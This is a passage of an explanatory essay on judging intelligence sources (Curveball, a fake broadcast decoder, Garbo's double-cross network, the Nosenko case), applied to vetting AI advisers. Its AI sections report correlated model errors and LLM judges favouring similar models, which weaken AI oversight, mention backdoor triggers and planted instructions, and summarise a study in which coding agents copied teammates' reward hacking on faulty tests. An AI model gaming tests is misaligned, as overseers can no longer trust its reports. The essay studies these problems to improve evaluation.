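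Curveball probably lied to get asylum. The CIA found no evidence that the Iraqi National Congress or anyone else had directed him, so a check only for hostile control would have cleared him.

The CIA had also run a poor test of Curveball. After American and allied forces found two trailers in Iraq in the spring of 2003, officials showed him photographs of them, and he picked out components that he said were like those he had described. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Curveball had every reason to recognise whatever the Americans hoped he would, so they learned very little from his answer. Agreeing was also safer for people inside the agency. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005) describes an analyst who argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied. The analyst's director accused him of "making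 waves", and he eventually had to leave the office.

### Why detail was poor evidence

At every stage, Curveball's defenders cited the technical detail in his account, treating a thorough description of a workable plant as evidence that the plant existed. But detail supports a claim only to the extent that it would be hard for a liar to produce.

Suppose a man who had worked on the trailers would give a workable description of them nine times in ten, and an impostor with no technical training would do so one time in twenty. A workable description then has a likelihood ratio of 18, and an analyst who began at even odds should end up about 95 per cent confident that the source had worked on them. Now suppose the impostor has studied chemical engineering, can use a library, and would succeed six times in ten. The ratio falls to 1.5, and the same reports should leave the analyst only 60 per cent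 confident. An analyst could therefore accept that Curveball knew chemistry and still doubt his story, because that knowledge would have made the story easier to invent.

A workable design shows that Iraq could have built such a plant, which few people disputed. The Commission found that the agencies had similarly gone from "could" to "did" when they assessed aluminium tubes Iraq was buying. Analysts concentrated on whether the tubes could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium, and gave too little weight to evidence that they suited ordinary rockets better.

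Some of Curveball's details were much more useful for testing his story. He named colleagues, gave the date of an accident and described the route that vehicles took through a particular site. Engineering skill would not help him fake these details, because they could be checked against things he did not control, such as whether the colleagues knew him and whether vehicles could take that route. A wall blocked the route, but the analysts explained it away and gave most weight to the fermentation equipment, which a clever man could have made up.

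### When the source reasons better

Curveball had, or claimed to have, an access advantage, but he did not reason better than the people reading his reports. WINPAC employed specialists who could tell whether a fermentation process made sense. When a source has a reasoning advantage, the evaluator may not be able to tell a workable design from one that only looks workable.

The likelihood ratio also shrinks when the source is an AI system that knows more engineering than any WINPAC analyst, because it could describe a convincing plant whether or not one existed. If it would do so 99 times in 100 either way, the ratio is 1 and the description provides no evidence that the plant exists. The system might also have studied the satellite pictures and described a route for the trailers that avoided the wall. It could do all this without intending to deceive, because an honest mistake can be just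 as detailed.

A contradiction still counts against such a source, perhaps more than it would against a human, who might just be tired. But the absence of contradictions counts for less as the source gets better at avoiding them.

Judging reports by their plausibility also works against surprising truths, as the number in the Admiralty code does. Before the war, several human sources said that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction. One of them explained that Iraq would never admit this because the admission would be tantamount to suicide in the Middle East. Intelligence officers dismissed such reports as disinformation. Post-war investigators reached much the same conclusion as the source, finding that Saddam had given up the weapons and did not want his enemies, above all Iran, to know how vulnerable he was. An adviser that reasons better than its evaluators will sometimes reach correct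 conclusions that strike them as absurd, and evaluators who judge by plausibility will then reject the adviser when it is most useful.

### Messages hidden in television broadcasts

A source may also offer a device whose workings nobody else may examine. In 2003 the CIA began to rely on software by the American developer Dennis Montgomery, who said it could find letters and numbers hidden in the broadcasts of Al Jazeera, the Qatari television network. *Montgomery v. Risen* (Contreras, 2016) summarises the journalist James Risen's account of what followed, from a book over which Montgomery sued him. Some strings consisted of "AF", "AA" or "UA" and a few digits, and CIA officials took them for the numbers of flights that al-Qaeda meant to attack. Others looked like map coordinates. In December 2003 Tenet took the information to President Bush, who ordered flights from France, Britain and Mexico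 grounded. A former CIA official told Risen that those at a White House meeting had briefly but seriously discussed shooting down airliners over the Atlantic.

News reports confirm the main points. Myers and Roston (2005), in *Bogus analysis led to terror alert in Dec. 2003*, reported for NBC that airlines had cancelled almost 30 international flights. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary at the time, told them there had been no secret messages, but said the analysis was not the only reason for the alert.

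After its airline's flights were cancelled, the French government demanded to know the source of the threat information. According to Daub's PBS report *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (2014), French engineers then examined the software and concluded that Montgomery's claims were a hoax, because an Al Jazeera picture had too few pixels to contain the messages. Public accounts of the French check rely largely on Risen, but John Brennan, who had run the centre that distributed threat intelligence in 2003, also told the Senate in 2013 that the software had turned out not to be a source of accurate information.

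A picture of a given size can carry only so much information, and if the messages need more than that, no decoder can have found them there. The engineers could make this pixel argument without knowing how the software was supposed to find the messages or being better at decoding than Montgomery, because they were testing something that had to be true if he was right. This is a promising way to check any source more skilled than its evaluators, wherever a claim has a consequence simple enough for them to test.

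American officials had seen demonstrations of Montgomery's technology, but he ran them. His business partner told the FBI that Montgomery had rigged one test, which was supposed to show the software recognising a toy bazooka from a distance. According to the partner, Montgomery used a hidden phone to signal an employee, who pressed a key to put a bazooka on the screen. Montgomery denies rigging any tests and says the Air Force verified them. A demonstration that the source controls is just another report from the source. The CIA could have made its own recordings, planted messages in some of them, and run the software with Montgomery out of the building.

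Montgomery lost his lawsuit. Pillard (2017), in *Montgomery v. Risen*, wrote for the appeals court that Risen's story was about "software that could never be verified". Montgomery had defied court orders to produce the software in two cases, in one of them under a penalty of $2,500 a day. The judges ruled that he had given them virtually no evidence that it worked, but they did not rule that it was fake. Secrecy had protected him much as it had protected the fabricator from the Iraqi National Congress. According to The New York Times' *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (2011), CIA officials came to believe in 2003 that the technology was fake, but apparently did not tell the military command that had a contract with his company. In 2009 the Air Force approved another deal, worth $3 million.

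### A result that outsiders could reproduce

A US standard for elliptic-curve cryptography, a common method of securing messages and signatures, relies on curves that the National Security Agency (NSA) generated from "seed" numbers. The NSA supplied the seeds without explanation for a standard adopted in 2000, and some cryptographers suspected that it had picked them to give itself secret access. An NSA employee recalled that they came from a joke phrase, which people spent years trying to guess. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* reported that an internal version of Claude had worked out in under half an hour that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Outsiders could check the result, and Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced it and described it in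 *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

Valsorda did not need to vet Claude, because anyone with the right generator and starting time can run the program and check whether it produces the published seeds. Each seed is 160 bits long, so a wrong recipe would produce a given one by chance about once in 10⁴⁸ tries. Hardly any false explanation could produce those exact numbers, whereas Curveball's design proved little because many different trailers could have made a workable weapons plant. The result doesn't show what the NSA was thinking, but it makes a backdoor much less plausible. The NSA employee had the advantage of access but sent the searchers in the wrong direction.

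### Vetting an AI system

A source's identity and access can be easier to check when the source is an AI system rather than a spy. An organisation that holds the model's files can confirm that today's model is the one it tested last month by computing a checksum, a short number that changes if anything in a file changes. A customer who uses a model over the internet has to trust the provider on this, much as the DIA trusted the BND. A log can also show which documents a system opened before it answered, whereas nobody in Washington could say what Curveball had seen. But the log will not show whether the system based its conclusion on those documents.

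For a model, the counterpart of a human source's motive is what its developers rewarded in training. Curveball's reporting improved while he needed asylum and declined once he had it, and Henoch was right to notice. Developers who train a model on people's ratings reward it for answers that people find convincing, and WINPAC's experience suggests that people find technical detail very convincing. An outside evaluator can ask what the developer rewarded and discount the model's claims accordingly. But a model may learn something other than what its developers meant to teach, so the answer is an imperfect guide to what the model learned.

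Like a human source, a model can come under hostile control, if someone tampers with its training data, alters its files, or plants instructions in a document it will read. Ordinary security measures help against all three, but nobody can yet read the inner workings of a large model well enough to be sure it contains no hidden trigger.

Having outsiders reproduce a result works very well for something like the seeds, but poorly for advice about whether to arm an ally. Another laboratory that gets the same recommendation from the same model has no published number to compare it with.

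Investigators finally exposed Curveball by finding his old boss and checking where he had been in 1998. Evaluators can't check an AI system this way when it concludes from public documents that a foreign leader is bluffing, because it doesn't claim to have witnessed anything. But they can still test it against facts it doesn't control, as investigators did with Curveball. They can ask the system which army units will stay in barracks if the leader is bluffing, and until what date, then check the barracks before they act.

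## Corroboration and common origin

An analyst who can check neither a claim nor the person making it usually looks for a second source. The NATO scale reserves its best credibility grade for information that other sources confirm. But as Goldman's arithmetic showed, agreement between two sources is evidence only to the extent that they could have been wrong independently. Most people would believe the farmer's story about the Friday crossing more readily if his neighbour had reported it too, but the neighbour's report adds nothing if he repeats whatever the farmer says.

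### What three reports are worth

Suppose the analyst thinks a Friday crossing 10 per cent likely and hears nothing from the farmer, but a lorry driver, a shopkeeper and a friendly foreign service each report that the army will cross. Each would report a crossing 80 per cent of the time if one were coming and 20 per cent of the time if none were, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The starting odds are 1 to 9. If all three found out separately, the analyst multiplies the odds by 4 three times and gets 64 to 9, or about 88 per cent. If the other two repeated what the driver told them, he can multiply by 4 only once, which gives 4 to 9, or about 31 per cent.

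Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose the shopkeeper and the foreign service each repeat the driver half the time and find out for themselves the other half. Once the driver has reported a crossing, the shopkeeper will also report it 90 per cent of the time if the driver's report is true (the 50 per cent he copies, plus half of 80) and 60 per cent of the time if it is false (50, plus half of 20). So his report multiplies the odds of a crossing by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, and so does the foreign service's.

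| How the sources found out | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability of a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| All three separately | 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 | 88% |
| Two separately, while the third copied | 4 × 4 = 16 | 64% |
| The driver separately, while the others copied him half the time | 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 9 | 50% |
| The driver separately, while the others always copied him | 4 | 31% |

An analyst who only counts reports gets 88 per cent in every row. Even copying half the time removes most of the benefit, because the copies also appear when the driver is wrong.

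### Tracing reports to their origin

Intelligence officers use the term circular reporting for reports that seem to confirm one another but come from the same origin. This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a driver tells a collector about a crossing and also tells his cousin, who tells a foreign intelligence service. The foreign service passes the story to an analyst without naming anyone. The analyst puts it in an assessment and shares that with the foreign service, which then cites the assessment as confirmation. Such loops are hard to see because each service disguises its sources. For the same reason, one man who sells the same story to two services will look like two sources.

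The analyst asks each collector who saw the bridging equipment, where and when they saw it, and who passed the story along. He traces each report back to an eyewitness or a document, or as far as he can. Then he groups the reports by origin and counts the origins. Dates help, because a source who reports the crossing only after the first report has circulated may have learned of it from that report.

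Shared mistakes are especially useful for detecting a common origin. Two people who separately saw the equipment will both say it was there, so their agreement doesn't show whether they have talked. But if both say there were 14 lorries when a photograph shows 11, they probably got the number from the same place.

Tracing reports back to their sources can reveal copying, but it may not reveal that an enemy controls several of those sources, because each can have his own address, handwriting and account of what he saw.

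### German spies under British control

A double agent pretends to work for one service while its opponent controls him. During the Second World War, Britain's security service, MI5, controlled so many German agents that Masterman (1972) could write in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the committee that decided what the agents could send, and wrote the book in 1945 as an official report. Andrew, in *MI5 in World War II*, puts the number of turned agents at 120.

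A German officer comparing these agents' reports would have found them reassuring. The committee removed glaring contradictions before the messages went out and kept the reports from looking too similar. If the Germans told an agent to look at factories in Wolverhampton, he went if he could, or someone went for him, so that his report would describe only what a nervous spy could have seen.

For a long time MI5 did not know that it had caught every German spy in Britain. The Germans had told one agent to order late breakfasts at a London hotel so that a contact could find him, which suggested that other spies were at large. MI5 therefore wrote each message as if an unknown spy might check it, and Masterman later thought this caution had wasted opportunities. The Germans also weakened their own checks by giving many new spies the name of an established agent to turn to in trouble. That agent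 almost always worked for the British already, so MI5 caught newcomers who might otherwise have provided independent reports.

### Garbo and the Normandy landings

The most successful double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British code-named Garbo. MI5's *Agent GARBO* describes how he offered his services to Britain three times in 1941 without success, so he persuaded the Germans to recruit him. He told them he was going to London but moved to Lisbon, where he wrote reports on Britain with the help of a guidebook. MI5 brought him to London in 1942. By 1944 he and his case officer, Tomás Harris, had invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and a Welsh nationalist in Swansea. Because the two men made up the sub-agents' reports, agreement between them gave the Germans no independent confirmation.

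Pujol and Harris spent about two years making the network believable before the deception it is famous for. In 1942 a sub-agent "on the Clyde" correctly reported in a letter that a convoy had sailed in Mediterranean camouflage. The convoy was part of the Allied invasion of North Africa. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be of use. The Germans told Pujol that they were sorry about the delay but that his last reports were "magnificent".

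The letter looked like a correct prediction and did the Allies no harm. A genuine spy might have sent it, but the British would have been just as willing to send it through a spy they controlled, so it should hardly have changed anyone's opinion about whether Garbo was genuine. Other parts of the preparation were riskier. Masterman explains that agents had to send a good deal of true information over months or years, and the committee had to weigh each release against what the enemy might do with it.

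Before the Normandy landings of 6 June 1944, the Allies wanted the Germans to expect the main attack further east, around Calais. The agents helped invent an army group in south-east England, supposedly under General Patton. Garbo also arranged to send an urgent warning at three in the morning on the day of the landings, but the German radio operator was not listening. The Germans blamed themselves for missing it and trusted him more. Three days later he reported that there had been 75 divisions in Britain on the day of the landings (the real number was about 50) and that none of Patton's had gone to Normandy. He said this showed that Normandy was a diversion. On 11 June Berlin told its Madrid office that his network's reports of the past week had been "confirmed without exception".

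The British had let Garbo and the other agents report real divisions as well as invented ones. When the real divisions reached France, the Germans could check the reports about them by questioning prisoners, and found them accurate. Masterman says this made the Germans equally ready to believe in the invented divisions, which they had not been able to check this way.

According to MI5, the Germans kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions around Calais through July and August. Garbo's reports were not the only reason. Hitler already thought Calais the most likely place for a landing, and the Allies backed up the agents' reports with dummy landing craft and false radio traffic. Masterman declined to say which part of the plan had contributed most.

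### What the Germans could have checked

The same planners who shaped the agents' reports also arranged what German cameras and radio receivers would pick up, so aerial photographs and intercepted messages only seemed independent of the agents. The Germans needed to test something that the British had not prepared. Pujol had once written from Lisbon that there were men in Glasgow who would do anything for "a litre of wine", and anyone who knew Glasgow could have told Berlin that this was odd. Interrogators used prisoners to confirm the real divisions, but they could also have asked whether the prisoners had ever met anyone from Patton's invented ones.

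In May 1944 the Germans arrested a member of the Abwehr, their military intelligence service, who had been secretly helping the British and knew that at least one prized agent was a fraud. The landings took place before they had worked out what he knew. Abwehr officers also had little wish to find out, because their standing depended on the agents they had recruited. The British once made an agent blunder on purpose so that the Germans would realise he was under British control and trust their other agents more, but the Germans went on trusting him.

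Too much agreement among their agents should have worried the Germans. Suppose a German analyst has to choose between Calais and Normandy, and each honest agent names the right place 80 per cent of the time. He also allows one chance in 20 that the British control all the agents and will have them name Calais only if the landing is in Normandy. If three agents all name Calais, the likelihood ratio in favour of Calais is about 8. It would be 64 if he assumed that the agents were independent. If ten agents all name Calais, the ratio falls to about 2, because ten honest agents would all be right only about one time in nine, which makes British control a serious alternative explanation.

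Suspecting every source also leads to mistakes. Andrew describes how Anthony Blunt, a Soviet spy inside MI5, sent Moscow so much good intelligence that it seemed too good to be true. In 1943 Soviet intelligence concluded that Blunt and the rest of the Cambridge Five, its best British agents, were part of a double-cross aimed at the Soviet Union. It accepted their information as genuine only a few months before the Normandy landings.

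### How often AI models make the same mistake

A person who asks AI models from three companies the same question is better placed than the Abwehr was, because no single opponent writes all three answers. But the models may have learned from much of the same text and by similar methods, so they may make the same mistakes without anyone arranging it.

Researchers look for such dependence mainly in the mistakes, since two good sources will agree on the truth anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Random choice is a low baseline, because a tempting wrong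 answer can attract independent sources. But one pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but an analyst who found two human sources sharing errors this closely would assume a common origin.

They also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even after allowing for shared developers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with 130 models and a measure that corrects for accuracy:

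similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on about 81 per cent of questions, so they will agree at least that often. If they agree on 90.5 per cent, they score 0.5, because 90.5 is halfway between 81 and 100. Goel and colleagues compared models only with those from other developers, and the scores still rose with ability. They also found that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model 71 per cent correct and a Llama model 67 per cent, although with an answer key the Qwen model got 41 per cent and the Llama model 51.

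Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, where 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean that they always erred together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges, where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation:

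n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three, that gives 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. Adding more models of the same kind helps very little, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ r, or about 1.8 here. The formula measures how much independent information the judges provide, not how accurately they will vote. When Hossain and colleagues combined six leading models with five weaker ones, the equivalent number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, but the original three still voted more accurately than all eleven together.

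Political advice is more like forecasting than like an exam, and models' errors may be more dependent on each other in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, so the three together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other crowds, so the comparison is rough. Voting among models doesn't reliably help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent.

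Some results are more encouraging. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation between Claude and Gemini on its 62 tasks, although most of the other models it tested were closely correlated. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that agreement between separately trained models can be very informative. Liu had one model answer each of 30 competition mathematics problems 12 times. The model's most common answer was correct on 11 problems. Of the 12 answers, the one that a panel of four different models favoured was correct on 17 problems, which was every problem where a correct answer was available.

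How much agreement helps depends partly on how many wrong answers are possible. Liu's panel was never unanimously wrong on 60 competition problems, where an answer can be almost any number and mistakes tend to differ. It was unanimously wrong on 3 per cent of a set of graduate science questions and on 14 per cent of a broader multiple-choice test. If a minister asks several models whether to arm an ally, yes or no, there is only one wrong answer, so all the mistaken models will agree. Asking each model how many brigades the neighbour will move, and by what date, would be better.

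Like any grades, these measurements depend on the answer key being right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models had got "wrong". On one of them, all 37 gave the same answer because the test was flawed. So when several models agree with each other but not with the experts, an evaluator can't tell from the agreement alone whether the models share a misconception or have noticed something the experts missed. Disagreement is easier to interpret, because if two models give incompatible answers, at least one must be wrong.

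### AI agents that copy one another

So far the models have answered separately. AI agents that work in a team can often read one another's work, so one agent's bad idea can spread to the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments that gave agents programming problems in which correct code would always fail one of the tests, because that test was faulty. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test, but agents could submit honest code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

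When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Marking the cheat as rejected helped only partly. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

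Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of cheaters on the first problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent in three rounds when honest agents kept quiet, but stayed at 12 per cent when they posted warnings.

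The comparison between neighbours cannot by itself show that agents copied each other, because Vaid did not randomly assign which agents would have cheating neighbours after the first round. The smaller experiments did control what each agent saw, and they make copying the most likely explanation. The effect also had limits, since no agent in the networks cheated on a second problem, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may be quite different for agents that write policy advice.

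A common origin can be hard to detect from wording. In one experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so a reader comparing the submissions for shared wording would have mistaken them for independent work. An organisation that wants independent opinions from several agents has to collect them before the agents see one another's answers, and keep a log of what each agent has read.

### A second source for a superhuman claim

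Suppose an AI system claims that a new catalyst would halve the energy needed to make fertiliser, and no chemist can follow its reasoning. The obvious second source is another developer's model. Suppose that model would endorse 95 per cent of the first one's correct claims and 60 per cent of its mistaken ones. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, which helps, but would raise a 10 per cent chance that the claim is correct to only about 15 per cent. The evaluator can make agreement stronger evidence by giving the second model the raw data without the first one's conclusion, and by choosing a model whose past mistakes were different.

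A laboratory test is much stronger evidence. If chemists make the catalyst and measure it, a real one might pass 95 per cent of the time and a useless one 2 per cent. The ratio is then nearly 48, which would raise the same 10 per cent to about 84. The chemists don't have to understand why the catalyst works, and misconceptions in the model's training text can't affect the chemical reaction. But the chemists have to run the test themselves, which nobody did with Montgomery's software. If an AI system chose the samples or analysed the results, its mistakes could affect the measurement.

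For a mathematical claim, a formal proof in a language such as Lean does the same job, as long as someone other than the model writes or checks the theorem statement. Otherwise, one misunderstanding could affect both the statement and the proof.

Neither test is possible for a decision such as arming an ally, so the evaluator can only get another model's opinion now and check the outcome later. The outcome is a good independent source because neither the adviser nor the evaluator controls it, but it can only add to the adviser's record. Garbo's letter about the convoy would have counted as a success in such a record. An evaluator can guard against this by recording when each prediction arrived and whether anyone could still have acted on it, and by giving little credit for predictions that a deceptive adviser could have gotten right without harming its own aims.

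## Testing whether a source is deceiving you

Garbo had a good record and a plausible network, but he was working for the British all along. To avoid the Germans' mistake, a service has to ask directly whether a source is deceiving it. The CIA spent more than ten years asking this about Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service. It imprisoned him as a fraud, then decided he was genuine and hired him. In *Nosenko* (1987), Richards Heuer, a CIA officer who had at first thought Nosenko was a fraud, sorts both sides' arguments by five criteria for detecting deception: motive, anomalies, litmus tests, cost accounting and prediction.

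### Nosenko's defection and imprisonment

Nosenko approached the CIA in Geneva in June 1962, while security officer for a Soviet disarmament delegation. He described KGB operations against the United States and Britain, said he did not want to defect because he had a wife and child at home, and agreed to meet again on later trips. The CIA's Soviet Bloc Division concluded from these meetings that the KGB controlled him. In January 1964 he came back to Geneva and asked to defect immediately. He also said he had been responsible for the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had lived in the Soviet Union and had assassinated President Kennedy two months earlier. He said the KGB had nothing to do with Oswald or the assassination.

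The CIA brought Nosenko to the United States in February and locked him up in April, later moving him to a unit it had built to hold him. Heuer records psychological intimidation and physical hardship, though not physical abuse. The interrogators also used the polygraph to frighten him, which made it useless as a test. In February 1967 Tennent Bagley, the division's deputy chief, set out the case against Nosenko in an 835-page report. Gordon Stewart, a senior officer who reviewed it, said it read like a prosecutor's brief. That autumn the CIA's director, Richard Helms, moved the case to the Office of Security, where Bruce Solie questioned Nosenko in a friendly way for nine months and decided he was genuine. The agency released him and began paying him as a consultant in March 1969. Helms had given Bagley a medal for unmasking Nosenko, and about four years later he gave Solie one for rehabilitating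 him.

Meanwhile, suspicion had spread to other sources. If the KGB had sent Nosenko, it was presumably protecting something valuable, such as a spy high up in the CIA. That spy could have betrayed the agency's other Soviet sources, so the KGB might control them too. This "master plot" theory came to include about a dozen sources. The hunt for the spy permanently damaged the careers of several innocent officers, and some of those involved even suspected the head of the CIA at some point.

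### Motive

An analyst who starts from motive asks what an enemy would gain by deceiving him, and whether it has the opportunity and means to do so. In 1962 the CIA had good reason to ask these questions about the KGB, which had recruited Kim Philby and George Blake in British intelligence and Heinz Felfe, who ran West Germany's counterintelligence work against the Soviet Union. Two defectors, Anatoliy Golitsyn and Michal Goleniewski, reported that the KGB also had someone in American intelligence, and Goleniewski's information had already led to the arrests of Blake and Felfe. The Soviets had also caught Pyotr Popov and Oleg Penkovsky, two important CIA sources in Soviet military intelligence, and the CIA did not know how.

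Golitsyn, who defected six months before Nosenko first appeared, predicted that the KGB would send someone to discredit him. Nosenko then described about ten operations that Golitsyn had already reported, although the two men had worked in different branches of the KGB. Nosenko also said the KGB had caught Popov by tracking letters in the post. If that was true, the CIA had no need to look for a traitor, which is what the KGB would want the CIA to think if there was one.

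Heuer thinks it would have been irresponsible not to take this possibility seriously. But he points out that motive, opportunity and means show only what could have happened. Most people have all three for cheating on their taxes but don't cheat. The analyst also has to find out whether the enemy makes a habit of this kind of deception. The KGB had used double agents to advance Felfe's career, but those agents knew little that was sensitive, so using them was no precedent for handing over a KGB staff officer.

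The cases that both Golitsyn and Nosenko had reported turned out to favour Nosenko. In three of the most important, Western services relied on Nosenko's more detailed information to stop the KGB operation. Nosenko also never criticised Golitsyn.

### Anomalies and inconsistencies

Counterintelligence officers most often look for things that don't fit, and Nosenko's story was full of them. He gave three different dates for joining the KGB, lied about his rank and could not describe how it hired staff. He claimed to have supervised the officers working against American code clerks in Moscow in 1960 and 1961, but did not know about some operations the CIA knew about. He also said the KGB had never questioned Oswald about his work as a US Marine radar operator, which the Americans found incredible.

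The CIA had created some of these anomalies itself. The senior case officer at the first meetings spoke mediocre Russian and took notes with many errors. A colleague who spoke Russian natively then dictated an English "transcript" from poor recordings, generally following those notes. Nosenko had described an American sergeant as a repairman of code machines. The transcript described the sergeant as a mechanic, and readers assumed he repaired cars. When Nosenko corrected this in 1964, his interrogators criticised him for changing his story. The CIA did not have an accurate Russian transcript until 1965.

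Other anomalies came from Nosenko's unusual life. His father was the Soviet minister of shipbuilding, and a family friend had got him into the KGB without the normal procedures. He lied about when he joined because he had failed an examination in Marxism-Leninism and graduated a year late. The interrogators were comparing him with an ordinary KGB officer.

Heuer's main objection is that many of the anomalies were just as consistent with a genuine defector as with a plant. Some even suggested that the defector was genuine, because the KGB would surely have made a false one memorise the date he joined. Suppose one in five genuine defectors would get that date wrong, but only one in 20 well-prepared plants would. A genuine defector would then be four times as likely as a plant to make the mistake.

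The number of anomalies in Nosenko's case impressed people, and small suspicions can add up. If 100 independent anomalies were each 5 per cent more likely to come from a plant than from a genuine source, together they would favour the plant explanation by about 130 to 1 (1.05¹⁰⁰). But many of Nosenko's anomalies were not independent, because they came from the same bad transcript or the same habit of boasting.

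### Litmus tests

An analyst applying a litmus test compares the suspect's story with something he is already sure of, such as the word of a trusted source. Believers in the master plot were sure that the KGB had a spy in the CIA and was running a large deception to protect him. If someone claimed to know about Soviet intelligence but could not report the spy or the deception, they assumed he was part of the deception. They also suspected sources who supported Nosenko's story.

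The test works only if the standard is true, and this one seems to have been false. To pass, an honest source would have had to invent a spy. The well-placed Soviet sources who later reported that Nosenko's defection had genuinely distressed the KGB would also have failed. The believers also applied their standard inconsistently. They trusted Golitsyn, who confirmed that he had known of Nosenko as a KGB officer, yet Bagley's report concluded that Nosenko had probably never been one.

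### Cost accounting

An analyst can estimate how much the source's information has hurt the enemy, instead of looking for flaws in his story. If the source has given away more than any deception could be worth, the analyst treats him as genuine. Solie relied mainly on this criterion and correctly concluded that Nosenko was genuine. Nosenko identified or gave leads to some 238 Americans and about 200 other foreigners the KGB had taken an interest in, and had information on about 2,000 KGB officers. The FBI opened at least nine new cases after Solie interviewed him. Golitsyn had said only that the KGB had bugged the American embassy in Moscow, but Nosenko said which offices had microphones and where. The State Department tore out the walls and found 52, of which 47 were still working.

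It is hard to know how much an enemy would sacrifice to deceive you. MI5 gave away true information to build up the credibility of its double agent Garbo. The KGB apparently knew from the beginning that the CIA and the British were tapping Soviet military telephone lines through a tunnel in Berlin, and let them listen for 11 months to protect its agent Blake. Heuer warns that cost accounting, which judges a source by what the enemy would have to give up, works in routine cases but may fail when the stakes are highest, because an enemy might then sacrifice almost anything.

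Valuable information suggests that a source is honest, but worthless information does not show that he is lying, since an honest man may know very little. Nosenko's accusers ignored this. They gave him no credit for reporting operations that another defector had already revealed, because the KGB lost nothing by revealing them again, and they called his reports of new operations doubtful because nobody could confirm them.

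### Prediction, and theories that explain everything

Heuer wished someone had explicitly asked what should happen next if Nosenko was a plant. The master plot theory did imply several answers. Interrogators with complete control over Nosenko might have expected him to confess, but he admitted only to some self-serving lies. If he was a plant, his best leads should have pointed to agents who had lost their access. Some did, but a significant number led to valuable KGB agents. Investigators should also have eventually found the supposed spy in the CIA, but they never did.

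The believers explained away each of these failures. When Nosenko admitted lying, they said he was trying to cover up holes in his story. When his information proved valuable, they concluded that the KGB was sacrificing it to protect a more important spy, and looked for that spy among more senior officers. Every piece of evidence seemed to fit because they kept changing what the theory required.

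This reasoning is a mistake in probability. Suppose an analyst in 1964 gives a 20 per cent chance to a limited plot, in which the KGB gives away only minor secrets, a 1 per cent chance to an enormous plot, in which it will give away anything, and a 79 per cent chance to no plot. A Warsaw Pact officer then hands over very important military documents for years, which a limited plot would never allow. That rules out the limited plot and leaves odds of 1 to 79 between the enormous plot and no plot, so the analyst should now think a plot just over 1 per cent likely. The believers in effect transferred all their confidence in the limited plot to the enormous one.

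To prevent this, they would have had to write down beforehand what evidence would count against the theory. They could have predicted, for example, that if Nosenko was a plant, no more than one in ten of his leads would expose a valuable agent, and that later KGB defectors would know of a spy in the CIA. They could also have set a limit on the secrets the KGB would sacrifice, because without one, no amount of good information could count in Nosenko's favor.

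The two explanations must also lead to different predictions. Nosenko became erratic and upset under aggressive questioning, and his interrogators took this as a sign of guilt. But an innocent defector whose future depended on being believed would have been upset too.

A source's defenders can protect their theory in the same way. Solie looked for innocent explanations and accepted that some anomalies might never have one. The analysts who trusted Curveball similarly explained away the wall in the satellite pictures. Solie appears to have been right, but he too should have said in advance what would change his mind.

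### Why Bagley and Solie disagreed

Heuer's central finding is that the criterion an investigator uses to judge a source determines which evidence he looks for, and may therefore determine his verdict. Bagley's division looked for inconsistencies, so it interrogated Nosenko harshly, produced more inconsistencies and neglected what he knew about the KGB. Solie judged Nosenko by the value of his information, so he encouraged him to talk and got more information of value. Each method produced evidence for the conclusion its user was inclined to reach.

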